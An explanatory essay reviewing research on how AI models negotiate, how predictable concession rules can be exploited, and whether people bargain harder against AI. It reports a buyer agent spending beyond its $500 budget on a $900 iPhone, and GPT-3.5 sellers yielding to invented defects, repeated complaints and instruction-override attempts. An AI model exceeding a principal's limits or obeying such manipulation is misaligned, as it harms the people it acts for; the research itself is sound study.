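In December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed a Yale University announcement about a study of negotiations among five leading AI models, without naming the models or the winner. The study is almost certainly the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues, four of whom work at Yale. That tournament also involved five models and 15,000 negotiations, but it dates from April, so the models are older than the December announcement might suggest.

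In the tournament, every model played both buyer and seller against every model. The most successful one opened far above its cost and then conceded enough to close. It took the largest share of the surplus and completed the most deals. The most accommodating model got the lowest share as a buyer, and its purchases fell through most often. This counts against the usual defence of soft negotiators, that they give up some money to get the deal.

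Bergemann and colleagues explain the advantage of slow concessions as price discrimination. Suppose the house seller doesn't know whether the buyer's limit is 228,000 or 235,000. If she starts at 234,000 and comes down gradually, a buyer with the higher limit may accept at 232,000, while one with the lower limit can still eventually buy at 228,000. If she drops to 228,000 immediately, either buyer pays 228,000. For the same reason, a buyer benefits from starting low and raising his bids slowly. Both strategies work only while the other side doesn't know that a better offer is coming.

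The weaker models did well only on items with a wide zone of possible agreement (ZOPA), where even a clumsy strategy can yield some gain. The stronger ones took a similar share on cheap and expensive items. But the 15,000 negotiations were among only five models, which leaves five bargaining styles to compare, and a model that opens high may also be better at something else. To show that the high opening offer caused the success, the researchers would have to make the same model open high in some negotiations and low in others.

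Current models can bargain hard when they are buying. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models ran simulated businesses and bargained with simulated suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81.1 percent of the bargaining range on average, and Kimi K2.6, the weakest, captured 59.6 percent. The agents did less well with suppliers who conceded little, and mostly bought elsewhere. Those suppliers made up 48 of the 424 honest ones on the list but received only 4.8 percent of the money spent with honest suppliers.

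### Cautious offers and a readiness to agree

Negotiators can reach similar results by making very different concessions. For *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Everybody valued a green chip at 50 cents, but each player had private values for the other colours, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, they can trade it for green chips and share a gain of 70 cents. Each player made three proposals per game and was paid their gains from one of their two games.

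The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro) and to groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that keeps a list of the values the other players might have, crosses out any that don't fit each acceptance or refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

In the version with three colours, people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain and GPT-4o about 62 percent. Gemini did worse. The Bayesian agents reached 74 to 80 percent across the versions, and made greedy proposals that the others often refused. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other people turned down many of them. The language models made cautious proposals that left much of the gain to the other side, and other copies nearly always accepted.

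The models lost no money overall by making generous offers here, though the offers look like deference. Each player was the proposer a third of the time, so a model that gave away 50 cents on its own turn could expect to get it back on someone else's. A human in the group could have accepted the generous offers and made stingy ones. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and models in a group, so they didn't measure what that person would have earned.

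AI agents showed a similar readiness to agree in supply-contract experiments. Kirshner, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behaviour*, report that AI suppliers and retailers negotiated prices and quantities much as people do but were more willing to close a deal. In the research paper, *Talking terms*, they compared the agents with people from an earlier study and varied what the retailer could learn about the supplier's costs. Liang and Xu summarise the outcome as more efficient but potentially less equal. Fewer failed talks help both parties on average, but if one party is much keener to agree, it may make most of the concessions.

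A high agreement rate alone is weak evidence that a model is soft. The models in Liang and Xu's experiment reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time, but good negotiators should reach agreement when a profitable deal exists. The models didn't rush, either. They took almost three rounds on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and the flagship models took longer than the weakest ones. Negotiations with no zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) are a better test of softness, and Bergemann and colleagues report that leading models sometimes fail to walk away from them.

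### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator might give too much away because it misreads the other party. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with a ten-term car purchase like the one in Venkit and colleagues' study. They used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1. They gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

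In their written reasoning, the models identified the other side's priorities from the list early and accurately. But when only the seller had the list, it used the information to accommodate the buyer, so the buyer did better than before and the seller did worse.

To see how this happened, Cosentino and colleagues scored every new offer in two ways:

concession = sum of the movements towards what the agent believes the other side wants

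own gain = average movement in the agent's favour on its own most important terms

Suppose the seller believes that the buyer needs the car quickly, so she makes a concession by cutting delivery from 30 days to 14. If she asks for a higher price in the same offer, she also scores an own gain, and the two together make a trade. If she changes nothing else, her own gain is zero and she has conceded without asking for anything in return. The agents often conceded this way, sellers more than buyers.

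The final deals depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the agents were instructed to value. People are susceptible to anchors too, and the experiment had no human negotiators for comparison, so it doesn't show that models are more susceptible than people. But it suggests that a person negotiating with such an agent should care a lot about who names the first price.

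Cosentino and colleagues also tried to fix this by having the agent write down, before each offer, what it would give and what it would ask for in return. Individual offers then looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

### Why models give ground

The popular explanation is that models concede because developers train them to be agreeable. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the bad deals that models accept to training that rewards fluency and agreeableness. Shah and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training made o4-mini try to build rapport when it should have been assertive. Neither study tested the idea. The natural test would be to run the same negotiations with the same model before and after assistant training, a comparison Yang and colleagues used to study sycophancy.

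Agreeableness alone does not easily explain the results from self-play. A model that is equally soft as buyer and seller should settle near the middle with its own copy, but GPT-4o-mini's sellers gave its buyers the whole surplus. In Liang and Xu's experiment, buyers took an average of 70 percent of the surplus in self-play between Qwen models, 50 percent between Gemini models and 40 percent between OpenAI models, all with the same instructions. The softness depends on the role, but not simply because seller agents treat the buyer as a customer to be served, since the OpenAI models should then have favoured the buyer as well.

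When Liang and Xu allowed agents to make only numerical offers, surplus moved towards the buyer for the two smaller OpenAI tiers and towards the seller for the two larger Gemini tiers. If politeness in conversation caused the concessions, this restriction should have made agents tougher across the board. Agreeable behaviour does seem to make agreement more likely. According to Shah and colleagues' summary of *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), a competition with about 120,000 negotiations between AI agents, agents that seemed warm reached agreement more often. But that result compares agents with different manners, and is little evidence of which stage of training produced those manners.

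There is better evidence that models sometimes close deals they should refuse. Stanford HAI describes a buyer agent with a $500 budget that negotiated the price of a $1,000 iPhone down to $900 and bought it. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), leading models playing sellers sold below their own cost in up to 38.3 percent of negotiations.

A badly chosen training reward can make a negotiator more inclined to agree. Bergemann and colleagues first trained small Qwen models on examples of good bargaining, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led them to close fewer deals. The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a reward that didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. The models closed more deals again but lost some of the surplus they had gained. This doesn't show that commercial models became inclined to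 agree in the same way. A different reward can have the opposite effect. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter buyer trained on bargaining captured 41 percent of the available gain from a GPT-5.4 seller, while GPT-5.4 captured 18 percent as a buyer.

Researchers have tested weak use of leverage more directly than any other explanation, because they can change an agent's bargaining position and leave everything else alone. Shah and colleagues varied bargaining power, Cosentino and colleagues varied information, and in both cases the advantage often failed to help the side that had it. The reason is less clear. Cosentino and colleagues suspect that models rely too heavily on specific numbers in the prompt or the conversation, which would also explain why buyers with a "target price" of 225,000 stuck to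 it.

Newer models can respond strongly to leverage when it is stated as a number. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. These figures accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their design could explain, far more than the model's capability or who made the first offer. The small models in the house sale were told only about a recession or a growing family, and would have had to work out themselves what that was worth in dollars.

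## How a predictable concession rule can be exploited

Suppose a seller asks $45,000 for a used car and takes $5,000 off every round, whatever the buyer offers. A buyer who notices this has no reason to haggle and only has to decide how long to wait before accepting.

Waiting has a cost. Each round takes time worth *k* dollars to him, and with probability *q* the talks break down before the next offer, perhaps because the seller gets fed up or somebody else buys the car. If the car is worth *v* to him and the current price is *p*, he gains v − p by accepting now. If he waits one round for a price cut of *c* and then accepts, his expected gain is:

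(1 − q)(v − p + c) − k

This is more than v − p whenever:

(1 − q)c − k > q(v − p)

The left side is the price cut he can expect, minus the cost of his time. The right side is the gain he could have now, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

Suppose the car is worth $40,000 to him, and each round costs him $100 and carries a 0.2 chance that the talks break down. The left side is then $3,900 in every round. At a price of $25,000, he would gain $15,000 by accepting, so the expected loss from a breakdown is a fifth of that, or $3,000, and he should wait. At $20,000, the expected loss is $4,000, so he should accept. He needs to think only one round ahead because he has more to lose as the price falls.

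Knowing the seller's concession rule can nearly double a buyer's average gain. A buyer who believes 35,000 is the seller's final offer accepts it and gains 5,000. If he knows that more cuts are coming, he waits for the price to fall to 20,000. His talks fail almost half the time before reaching that price, but his average gain is still just under 10,000.

The cost of time hardly matters in this example. Even at $500 a round, the buyer would still wait for 20,000. The chance of a breakdown matters much more:

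| Chance of breakdown per round | First price the buyer should accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (he waits until the car is free) |
| 0.2 | 20,000 |
| 0.3 | 25,000 |
| 0.4 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 35,000 |

A seller who often walks away loses sales. If she has a 0.5 chance of walking away each round, the buyer will accept 35,000, but her price takes two rounds to fall that far from 45,000, and by then three-quarters of the talks have ended. She would do better to open at 35,000, which he would accept immediately, so she would never have to carry out the threat.

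Smaller price cuts also help the seller. If she comes down by 1,000 a round instead of 5,000, the buyer with a 0.2 chance of breakdown accepts 36,000. Starting much higher than that would be risky, though, if one in five negotiations collapses each round.

A firm reservation price limits what the buyer can gain by waiting. If the seller never goes below 30,000, the buyer accepts at 30,000 because no further cut is coming, and she gets 10,000 more than she did without a floor. The floor keeps her from selling at a loss, but a patient buyer can still bring her down to it every time and, if the car is worth 30,000 to her, take the whole surplus.

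### A seller who always proposes the midpoint

The seller above ignores the buyer's bids. Another simple rule is to propose the midpoint between her own last price and his latest bid. Suppose he bids 9,000 and repeats that bid every round:

| Seller's price | Gap to the bid |
|---|---|
| 45,000 | 36,000 |
| 27,000 | 18,000 |
| 18,000 | 9,000 |
| 13,500 | 4,500 |

The gap halves each time, so after *n* counteroffers the price is:

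bid + (opening price − bid) / 2ⁿ

The buyer keeps his offer at 9,000, and the seller's price gets closer to it the longer he waits. He can still use the waiting rule to decide when to stop, with *c* now equal to half the gap. At 27,000 he waits, because the next cut is worth 7,100 to him on average and he risks 2,600. But at 18,000 the next cut is worth only 3,500 and he risks 4,400, so he accepts. He pays 2,000 less than he paid the seller with fixed steps, and finishes in two rounds instead of five.

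The midpoint rule also gives the buyer a reason to bid lower. Every 1,000 he takes off his bid lowers the first counteroffer by 500 and the second by 750, so his best bid is the lowest one that doesn't end the talks.

Splitting the difference seems fair because people expect the other side to do it too. If the buyer also proposed the midpoint on each of his turns, the offers would run 27,000, 18,000, 22,500, 20,250 and so on, settling at 21,000. Keniston, Larsen and colleagues prove in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining* (2021) that such a sequence always ends two-thirds of the way from the first offer to the second. The buyer instead pulls the price towards 9,000 by refusing to move.

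A floor of 30,000 stops this seller before she concedes to her first midpoint. A credible threat to walk away helps her less than it helped the seller with fixed steps. Even if she ends the talks half the time, the buyer pays no more than 27,000, because she gave away 18,000 in her first move.

### GPT-3.5 sells a used car

The opening price of 45,000, the steps of 5,000 and the bid of 9,000 come from a real conversation in *Negotiating with LLMs* (Schneider, Haag and Chandra Kruse, 2023). The researchers invited visitors at a public event in central Europe to buy a car from GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT. They told the model that similar cars sold for between 10,000 and 50,000 dollars, and instructed it to maximise the price, negotiate hard and agree on a fair price. The model introduced itself as a robot named R3D3. The researchers told participants to pay as little as possible, using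 any approach they liked.

The 41 negotiations lasted about eight minutes each. The average price was about $21,700, with a standard deviation of $11,300. A quarter of the participants never got the price below $30,000, while about a tenth (roughly four people) got it below $10,000, including one who got the car for free.

The average price apparently includes offers that nobody accepted, because the researchers' regression has a price for all 41 talks and only about 60 percent of them ended in a deal.

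In one conversation, the buyer typed three numbers and gave no arguments:

| Buyer's bid | Model's new price | Actual midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 40,000 | 27,000 |
| 20,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| 15,000 | 30,000 | 25,000 |

The model proposed to meet "somewhere in the middle", but its prices were far from the middle. It cut its price by 5,000 each time. When the buyer's third bid came in 5,000 lower than his second, the model called it "another step in the right direction" and cut another 5,000. The size of the concession doesn't seem to have depended on what the buyer offered, so he could get another one just by replying.

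But three equal cuts are weak evidence of a rule, and the same model with the same instructions behaved differently with other buyers. It stayed at 40,000 while one buyer bid 20,000, 19,000 and 20,000 again. It told another, who was offering 12,000, that 34,000 was final. Once it raised its price from 42,000 to 43,500 and described this as meeting in the middle, although 43,500 was the midpoint between its own previous two prices. Schneider and colleagues found that buyers who sent only numbers often brought the price down considerably but could not push it down indefinitely.

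This inconsistency protects a seller. If the buyer in the first example thinks there is only a 50% chance of another 5,000 cut, and that the price will otherwise stay the same, waiting is worth 1,900 a round to him instead of 3,900. He then accepts 30,000 instead of holding out for 20,000. In the experiment, people commonly gave up after the model had refused at least twice. Some of those who never got below 30,000 may have met more refusals by chance, rather than bargained badly.

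### Repeated complaints and invented defects

Buyers who complained about the car could get much larger cuts than buyers who typed numbers. One told the model that the paint had rust spots, and it lowered the price to 10,000 as its "final offer". He then asked for winter tyres. The model offered to include them for 11,000, but when he said he wanted money off instead, it made a final offer of 9,500. When he mentioned a torn seat, it lowered its final offer again, to 9,000.

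The car and these defects were fictional. The prompt gave no make, age or condition, so the model had nothing to check a complaint against. It made up details when people asked, and the car was a BMW in one conversation and an Audi in another. A buyer's claim that the car had rust was as well founded as any detail the model had invented. A human seller who had looked at a real car would know whether it was rusty.

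That explains why a false complaint worked once, but not why the same complaint could work twice. One buyer wrote that without an airbag the car was worth only its scrap value, and the model asked for 3,000. He pasted in the same sentence again, and it asked for 2,000, though the price already reflected the missing airbag. The model seems to have treated the second message as a new reason for a discount, whereas a person would have replied that they had just discussed this.

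Repeating a demand did not reliably work either. In the researchers' own demonstration, the model listed the factors behind its price of 37,000 but left out the car's year of manufacture. The researchers demanded 5,000 off for the omission, without arguing that the car was old, and the model agreed. When they sent the same demand again, the price stayed at 32,000.

In the waiting rule, *k* is close to zero for a complaint because typing one takes almost no effort, and complaining makes a price cut more likely. The risk of losing the deal should hold the buyer back, but here that risk was often small. In one conversation, the model asked for 40,000 dollars and wished the buyer a nice day, but it resumed negotiating when he asked whether they could start again. He proposed 2,000 dollars up front and 100 a month for two years, which the model added up to 4,400 dollars and accepted.

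Schneider and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training models to follow instructions was partly responsible, because it may incline them to agree with people's claims. In informal interviews afterwards, some participants said that the model would believe everything. One buyer told the model he wanted to pay between 15,000 and 20,000 dollars, and it offered 20,000 as the middle of that range. When he pointed out that this wasn't the middle, the model apologised and lowered its price by 2,500 dollars, to 17,500.

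Some low prices in the study came from attempts to override the model's instructions, which is a security problem rather than a concession.

The researchers also report that buyers who wrote shorter messages got better prices. But the coefficient in their regression is negative, which means longer messages went with lower prices. That would fit the success of the complaints, which take more words than a bare number. This is a correlation among 41 conversations, and nobody assigned people to write long or short messages.

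### Missing comparisons

The study shows that GPT-3.5 could give away a car, but it had no human seller for comparison, so it can't show that people got more from GPT-3.5 than they would have from a person. Participants also chose their own tactics, so the study can't measure the effect of any one tactic.

The prompt gave the model no reservation price. As the seller, it had no cost to cover and no other buyer, so even a price of 9,000 broke no limit it had been given. The 10,000 to 50,000 range described the prices of similar cars. The average price of 21,700 would give the buyers a share of 0.71 only if that range were the zone of possible agreement. The instruction to agree on a fair price also conflicts with the instruction to maximise it, so the model may have made some of its concessions because it was trying to be fair, as instructed. The researchers tried a lower limit of 30,000 in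 their pilot tests but report no results from it.

The setting was unusual in other ways. The screens faced the public, passers-by watched, and about a quarter of the negotiations had two people on the buyer's side. The car was imaginary, so buyers lost nothing if the talks collapsed. With an audience, it is also more fun to get a robot to give a car away than to pay 25,000 for it.

The model is also old, and very different from GPT-5, which took the larger share when it negotiated against business students. The experiment is mainly useful for showing how one early model could fail and for suggesting tactics to try on newer ones.

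### Hard bargaining between people

Tough bargaining also works against human opponents. Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues (2014), in *Being tough or being nice?*, combined 34 studies of distributive bargaining and found that hard strategies, such as high demands and small concessions, led to better economic results, while soft strategies left people feeling better about each other. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, soft strategies did not do better when a failed negotiation was likely or costly.

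Hard bargainers did best when they were told to maximise their own result and when they knew the bargaining zone. The people buying a car from GPT-3.5 were told to pay as little as possible and were given a price range. So at least part of their gain is what we would expect tough buyers to get from any seller.

Tone also affects the price a buyer gets. HKUST (2022) describes research in which experimenters posed as iPhone buyers on the classifieds site Craigslist. Firm messages brought systematically larger discounts than warm ones. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm and friendly buyers paid 15 percent more on average. People also commonly open with a low bid. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations*, which pools 90 studies with 16,334 participants, reports a correlation of 0.62 between the size of the first offer and the value of the agreement.

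People also tend to propose the midpoint. In the data that Keniston and colleagues collected from seven markets, about 18 percent of counteroffers between used-car dealers and 12 percent of those on eBay fell at the midpoint of the last two offers. The other side accepted midpoint offers more often than slightly more generous ones. According to the published version, *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (2024), it was also less likely to walk out after one. It is therefore reasonable for a seller to propose the midpoint, as long as she doesn't do it every time. People were less likely to propose it when the buyer's first bid was very low compared with the asking price, which is when the rule costs a seller most.

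In the conversation with the bare numbers, GPT-3.5 conceded more slowly than people settling injury claims. The same researchers measure a concession as a fraction of the gap between the last two offers, so a midpoint offer scores 0.5. The people averaged 0.3 to 0.4 in every round, while the model's three cuts score 0.14, 0.25 and 0.25. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a study of bargaining over more than 25 million eBay listings, describes human concessions as gradual and reciprocal. The model's concessions were also gradual, but it got nothing in return for them.

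Invented defects may have worked on GPT-3.5 because it knew nothing about the car it was selling. Lee and Ames (2017) found in *“I can’t pay more” versus “It’s not worth more”* that pleading a limited budget worked better on human sellers than criticising the goods, partly because sellers took it as a sign of the buyer's true limit. But the difference shrank when the seller knew little about what the object was worth. A fair comparison with GPT-3.5 would need a human seller who had never seen the car, and that seller might well believe a false claim about rust.

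Hard bargaining between people risks ending without a deal, which the car buyers mostly avoided. Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023), in *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, had 173 people negotiate in an online chat to buy a factory from an experimenter following a script. Any price between 12 and 30 million euros was better for both sides than no deal. When the seller matched each concession in full, 14.0 percent of buyers ended up without a deal, compared with 68.2 percent when the seller returned only a quarter of each concession.

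A breakdown rate of 68.2 percent over six rounds works out to a chance of about 0.17 per round if the risk is the same in every round, close to the 0.2 in the car example. A rate of 14.0 percent works out to about 0.025. The conversion is rough because the experimenters asked people to wait until the last round before deciding. Participants also received 15 euros whatever happened, so they lost little by walking out in anger. Still, someone who plans to hold firm against a human opponent should expect a real chance of losing the deal. Anger was one of the reasons talks broke down in this experiment. GPT-3.5 ended talks after a threat and after an insult, but a buyer who politely repeated himself ran little risk of that.

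The same script also differs from the model in how it responds when the buyer gives no new reason to concede. If the buyer's new bid was no better than his last one, the seller conceded nothing. If he repeated an argument, the seller repeated its answer with phrases such as "As I said before". The researchers designed these responses so that the seller would pass for a person, and they excluded only two participants for suspecting otherwise. By these standards, cutting the price for a worse bid or a repeated complaint isn't normal human behaviour. But the script shows how the experimenters thought a firm seller would act, and untrained people selling a car in front of a crowd may be less firm.

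### Obstinacy and reputation

The waiting rule depends on the seller conceding on a schedule, but a human seller may hold out because she knows that the buyer is waiting for her to give in. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, model this by supposing that each side has a small probability of being obstinate, meaning that it demands a fixed share of the surplus and never accepts less. Ordinary negotiators then have a reason to pretend to be obstinate, because the other side may believe it. Bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will give in first.

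Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, gives a simplified version. Suppose the buyer demands a share *B* and the seller a share *S*, which together come to more than 1. If the buyer gives in now, he gets 1 − S. Waiting costs him a fraction *r* of that amount per round, but if the seller gives in, he gains an extra B + S − 1. He doesn't care whether he waits when the seller gives in at this rate:

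rate = r(1 − S) / (B + S − 1)

If both demand 0.7 and waiting costs 10 percent a round, the rate is 0.075. This is the same comparison as in the waiting rule, with the buyer's impatience in place of a breakdown. In equilibrium, the seller gives in just often enough that the buyer gains nothing by waiting. But a seller with a fixed schedule of price cuts doesn't adjust to the buyer, so the buyer can profit by waiting.

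The model also shows how much a reputation for softness costs. If the two sides are equally impatient and make equal demands, but the seller is less likely to be obstinate, she has to give in at the very start with probability:

1 − (chance that the seller is obstinate) / (chance that the buyer is obstinate)

When the buyer and the seller each have a 5 percent chance of being someone who never concedes, the probability that the seller concedes immediately is zero, and neither side has an advantage. When the seller's chance is only 0.1 percent, that probability is 0.98. A buyer who is nearly certain that the seller will concede can therefore expect her to do so immediately, even if he is almost certainly bluffing.

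In this theory, showing any flexibility amounts to giving in, because the other side then has no reason to move. A buyer who hears three "final offers" in a row, each lower than the last, can tell that the seller is flexible. People seem to understand the value of looking stubborn. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in laboratory experiments and found that participants imitated obstinate opponents, broadly as the theory predicts. In a related model, from *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, a negotiator who can credibly threaten to leave gains bargaining power at the other's expense.

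A human seller who concedes predictably can be exploited in the same way, but buyers are more likely to know in advance how a company's AI agent behaves. The agent deals with many customers who can share their experiences, so a buyer can arrive already knowing that the price drops if he waits, whereas a person selling one car meets strangers who don't know whether she will hold out. Reputation would help an agent known never to lower its price, since buyers would have no reason to wait.

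The gains most likely to be specific to AI are therefore the second discount for the same airbag, the price cut in return for a lower bid, and the deal reopened after goodbye. A low opening bid, a firm tone and some patience would probably have worked on a human seller too. To tell the two kinds of gain apart, researchers would have to test buyers against both a current model and human sellers with the same information, and assign some buyers to repeat a complaint the seller had already answered. If human sellers also gave a second discount for the airbag, the weakness would be common to badly informed sellers in general.

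## Whether people bargain harder against an AI

Many people would be embarrassed to repeat a complaint to a human seller, even if they knew it would work again, but might not mind repeating it to a program. However, a buyer who makes stingier offers to an AI earns more only if the AI accepts enough of them. Many experiments show how people treat an AI opponent but not whether that treatment earns them more.

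### Taking advantage of a cooperative partner

The clearest evidence that people are willing to exploit an AI comes from games in which the AI can't retaliate. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States. Each person played one game, once, with either an anonymous human or an AI.

In the Trust game, the first player can stop immediately, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for her partner. A point was worth two cents. Of the second players who were left the decision, 75 percent chose 70 points each when the first player was a human, but only 34 percent did when it was an AI.

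In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 points each if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 100. If both defect, they get 30 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma and nothing in Chicken. These are the results for the first four experiments, in percent:

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
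|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56 | 55 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust, second player | 79 | 83 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59 | 52 | 49 | 36 |
| Chicken | 67 | 70 | 69 | 56 |
| Stag Hunt | 78 | 79 | 86 | 80 |

People took advantage of the AI when they could gain by doing so. They expected it to be about as cooperative as a human, so mistrust doesn't explain why they cooperated with it less. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because few people defected against the AI in the Stag Hunt, where a player who defects against a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but gets 50 points instead of 100.

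The last experiment used a new game, in which the second player could take a risk to do the first player a favour, with nothing to gain. The first player then chose between a dollar each and two dollars for himself. First players returned the favour 43 percent of the time when the partner was human and 22 percent when it was an AI. Those who kept the two dollars felt significantly less guilty when the partner was an AI.

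The result for the second player in the Trust game is much stronger than the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, and the differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken would narrowly miss the 5 percent threshold with the more common two-tailed test. In a repeat of the Chicken experiment, people cooperated with the AI more than before. The Trust game result held up when the researchers repeated the experiment and told some people that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* describes a later study in which people exploited AI agents labelled female more than humans with the same label.

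The AI in the 2021 games was a simple program that cooperated as often as people had in the same position. Based on the rates above, second players whose partner trusted them averaged about 90 points with an AI and 77 with a human. Exploiting the program always worked because it couldn't refuse anything, but a seller who can reject an offer is harder to exploit.

### Three stages of offers over 100 points

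Fu and colleagues ran an experiment in which the AI could refuse. In March 2026, at a University of Osaka laboratory, 78 people each played ten rounds of a bargaining game. A third of them played each other. Another third played GPT-5.4, knowing that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay. The rest played GPT-5.4 under a rule that could turn an AI's points into a participant's pay.

Two players divide 100 points. The first mover offers the second mover some of them. If the second mover refuses, she makes a counteroffer, and if the first mover refuses that, he makes a final offer. If she refuses again, both get nothing. With each new stage, the first mover's points keep only 60 percent of their value and the second mover's only 40 percent.

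To find out what two purely selfish players would do, start at the end and work backwards:

- In the last stage, the second mover gets nothing if she refuses, so she accepts even an offer of zero. The first mover keeps 100 points, which are worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36 to him by then.
- In the middle stage, she therefore has to offer him 60 points, because 0.6 × 60 = 36. She keeps 40, which are worth 0.4 × 40 = 16 to her.
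- In the first stage, he has to offer her only 16 points, and he keeps 84.

This method is called backward induction. If δ₁ is the first mover's discount factor and δ₂ the second mover's, the opening offer is:

100 × δ₂ × (1 − δ₁)

Hardly anybody played this way. Of people's 390 opening offers, one was exactly 16 and one was lower. GPT-5.4 didn't either, although it was told to earn as many points as possible. It opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds.

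| | Human opponent | AI | AI with a human beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits among 130 openings | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opponent accepted a person's opening offer | 88.5% | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| People accepted an opening offer below 50 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Agreement in stage 1 | 88.5% | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| Agreement in stage 2 | 0.8% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
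| Agreement in stage 3 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| No agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's earnings when moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's earnings when moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

People bargained harder against the AI when they moved first. They offered it 3.5 points less than they offered a human and proposed an equal split a third as often. They did not reach agreements any sooner with humans than with the AI.

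### Whether the lower offers paid

First movers earned 5 points more a round against the AI than against people, probably mostly because of what happened after a refusal. Human opponents refused 15 of the 130 opening offers, and 11 of those 15 rounds ended with no deal. The AI refused 20 of 130, then made counteroffers that gave the person 58 points on average, worth about 35 after the discount. If people accepted all 20 counteroffers, this added 5.4 points a round when averaged over all 130 rounds, slightly more than the whole difference in earnings. People's lower offers to the AI left them with more when it accepted, but it accepted slightly less often than human opponents did, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

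The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 outside the experiment, with 100 responses to every possible opening offer. When the model refused, it usually offered the person 60 points, worth 36 by then. So a first mover who accepts that counteroffer can expect to earn:

chance of acceptance × (100 − offer) + chance of refusal × 36

| Opening offer | Chance that GPT-5.4 accepts | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
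| 24 | 30% | 48.0 |
| 30 | 62% | 57.1 |
| 34 | 84% | 61.2 |
| 38 | 98% | 61.5 |
| 42 | about 100% | about 58 |

Lowering the offer from 42, roughly what people offered each other, to 38 gains 3 or 4 points, but lowering it further to 30 loses them again. The average offer of 38.2 was therefore close to the best one. Individual offers varied, however, and a person who always offered 38 would have earned about 61 points a round instead of the actual 56.3. Knowing the model's habits would have added about 5 points, still leaving the person far short of 84.

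GPT-5.4 kept people away from 84 by making very low offers unprofitable. It refused offers that a player who cared only about points would have accepted. For example, it turned down an offer of 30 more than a third of the time, then usually asked for 40 in the next stage, when 40 points were worth only 16 to it. All 20 of its refusals in the plain AI condition lost it points in this way.

People may also have learned to do better against the AI. Their opening offers fell by almost a point a round in all three conditions. In one of the paper's regressions, which allows a separate trend for human pairs, first movers' earnings rose by about 0.7 points a round against the AI but did not rise against humans. The difference between the two trends isn't significant at the 5 percent level, and ten rounds are too few to show where the improvement would stop.

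Averaged over both roles, people earned 46.5 points a round against the AI and 44.7 against humans. The opponent effect, the gain from facing an AI instead of a human, was therefore about 2% of the original 100 points. The players exchanged only numbers, so the result is weak evidence of what people can get from an agent by arguing with it.

### Calling a human an AI

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of believing that an opponent is an AI. The researchers put 2,234 people in groups of three and labelled some of them "AI" on the other players' screens. Every player was human, and nobody could see their own label. Each group had two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing. The groups stayed together for ten rounds.

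In groups where some players were labelled AI and others human, those labelled AI earned 72.5 pence a round and those labelled human earned 87.9, a gap of about 18 percent. When people labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

About 71 percent of the difference in earnings came from worse terms in the final agreement, and the rest from being left out of agreements more often. Players presented as human seem to have benefited from being in mixed groups, where they earned 87.9 pence, compared with 80.5 in groups where everyone was presented as human.

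But the researchers also expected people to keep more points in two-player deals with an "AI" than with a "human", which they called exploitation. They found no clear difference, as people kept 5.37 points with an "AI" and 5.26 with a "human". Starting with a lower offer evidently didn't ensure a better final deal.

The experiment shows that people will offer less to an opponent simply because they think it is an AI. But a haggling customer usually faces only one seller and can't threaten to make a deal with a third player instead.

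### When a person gets the AI's money

If people exploit an AI because they think nobody loses, reminding them of its owner should make them gentler.

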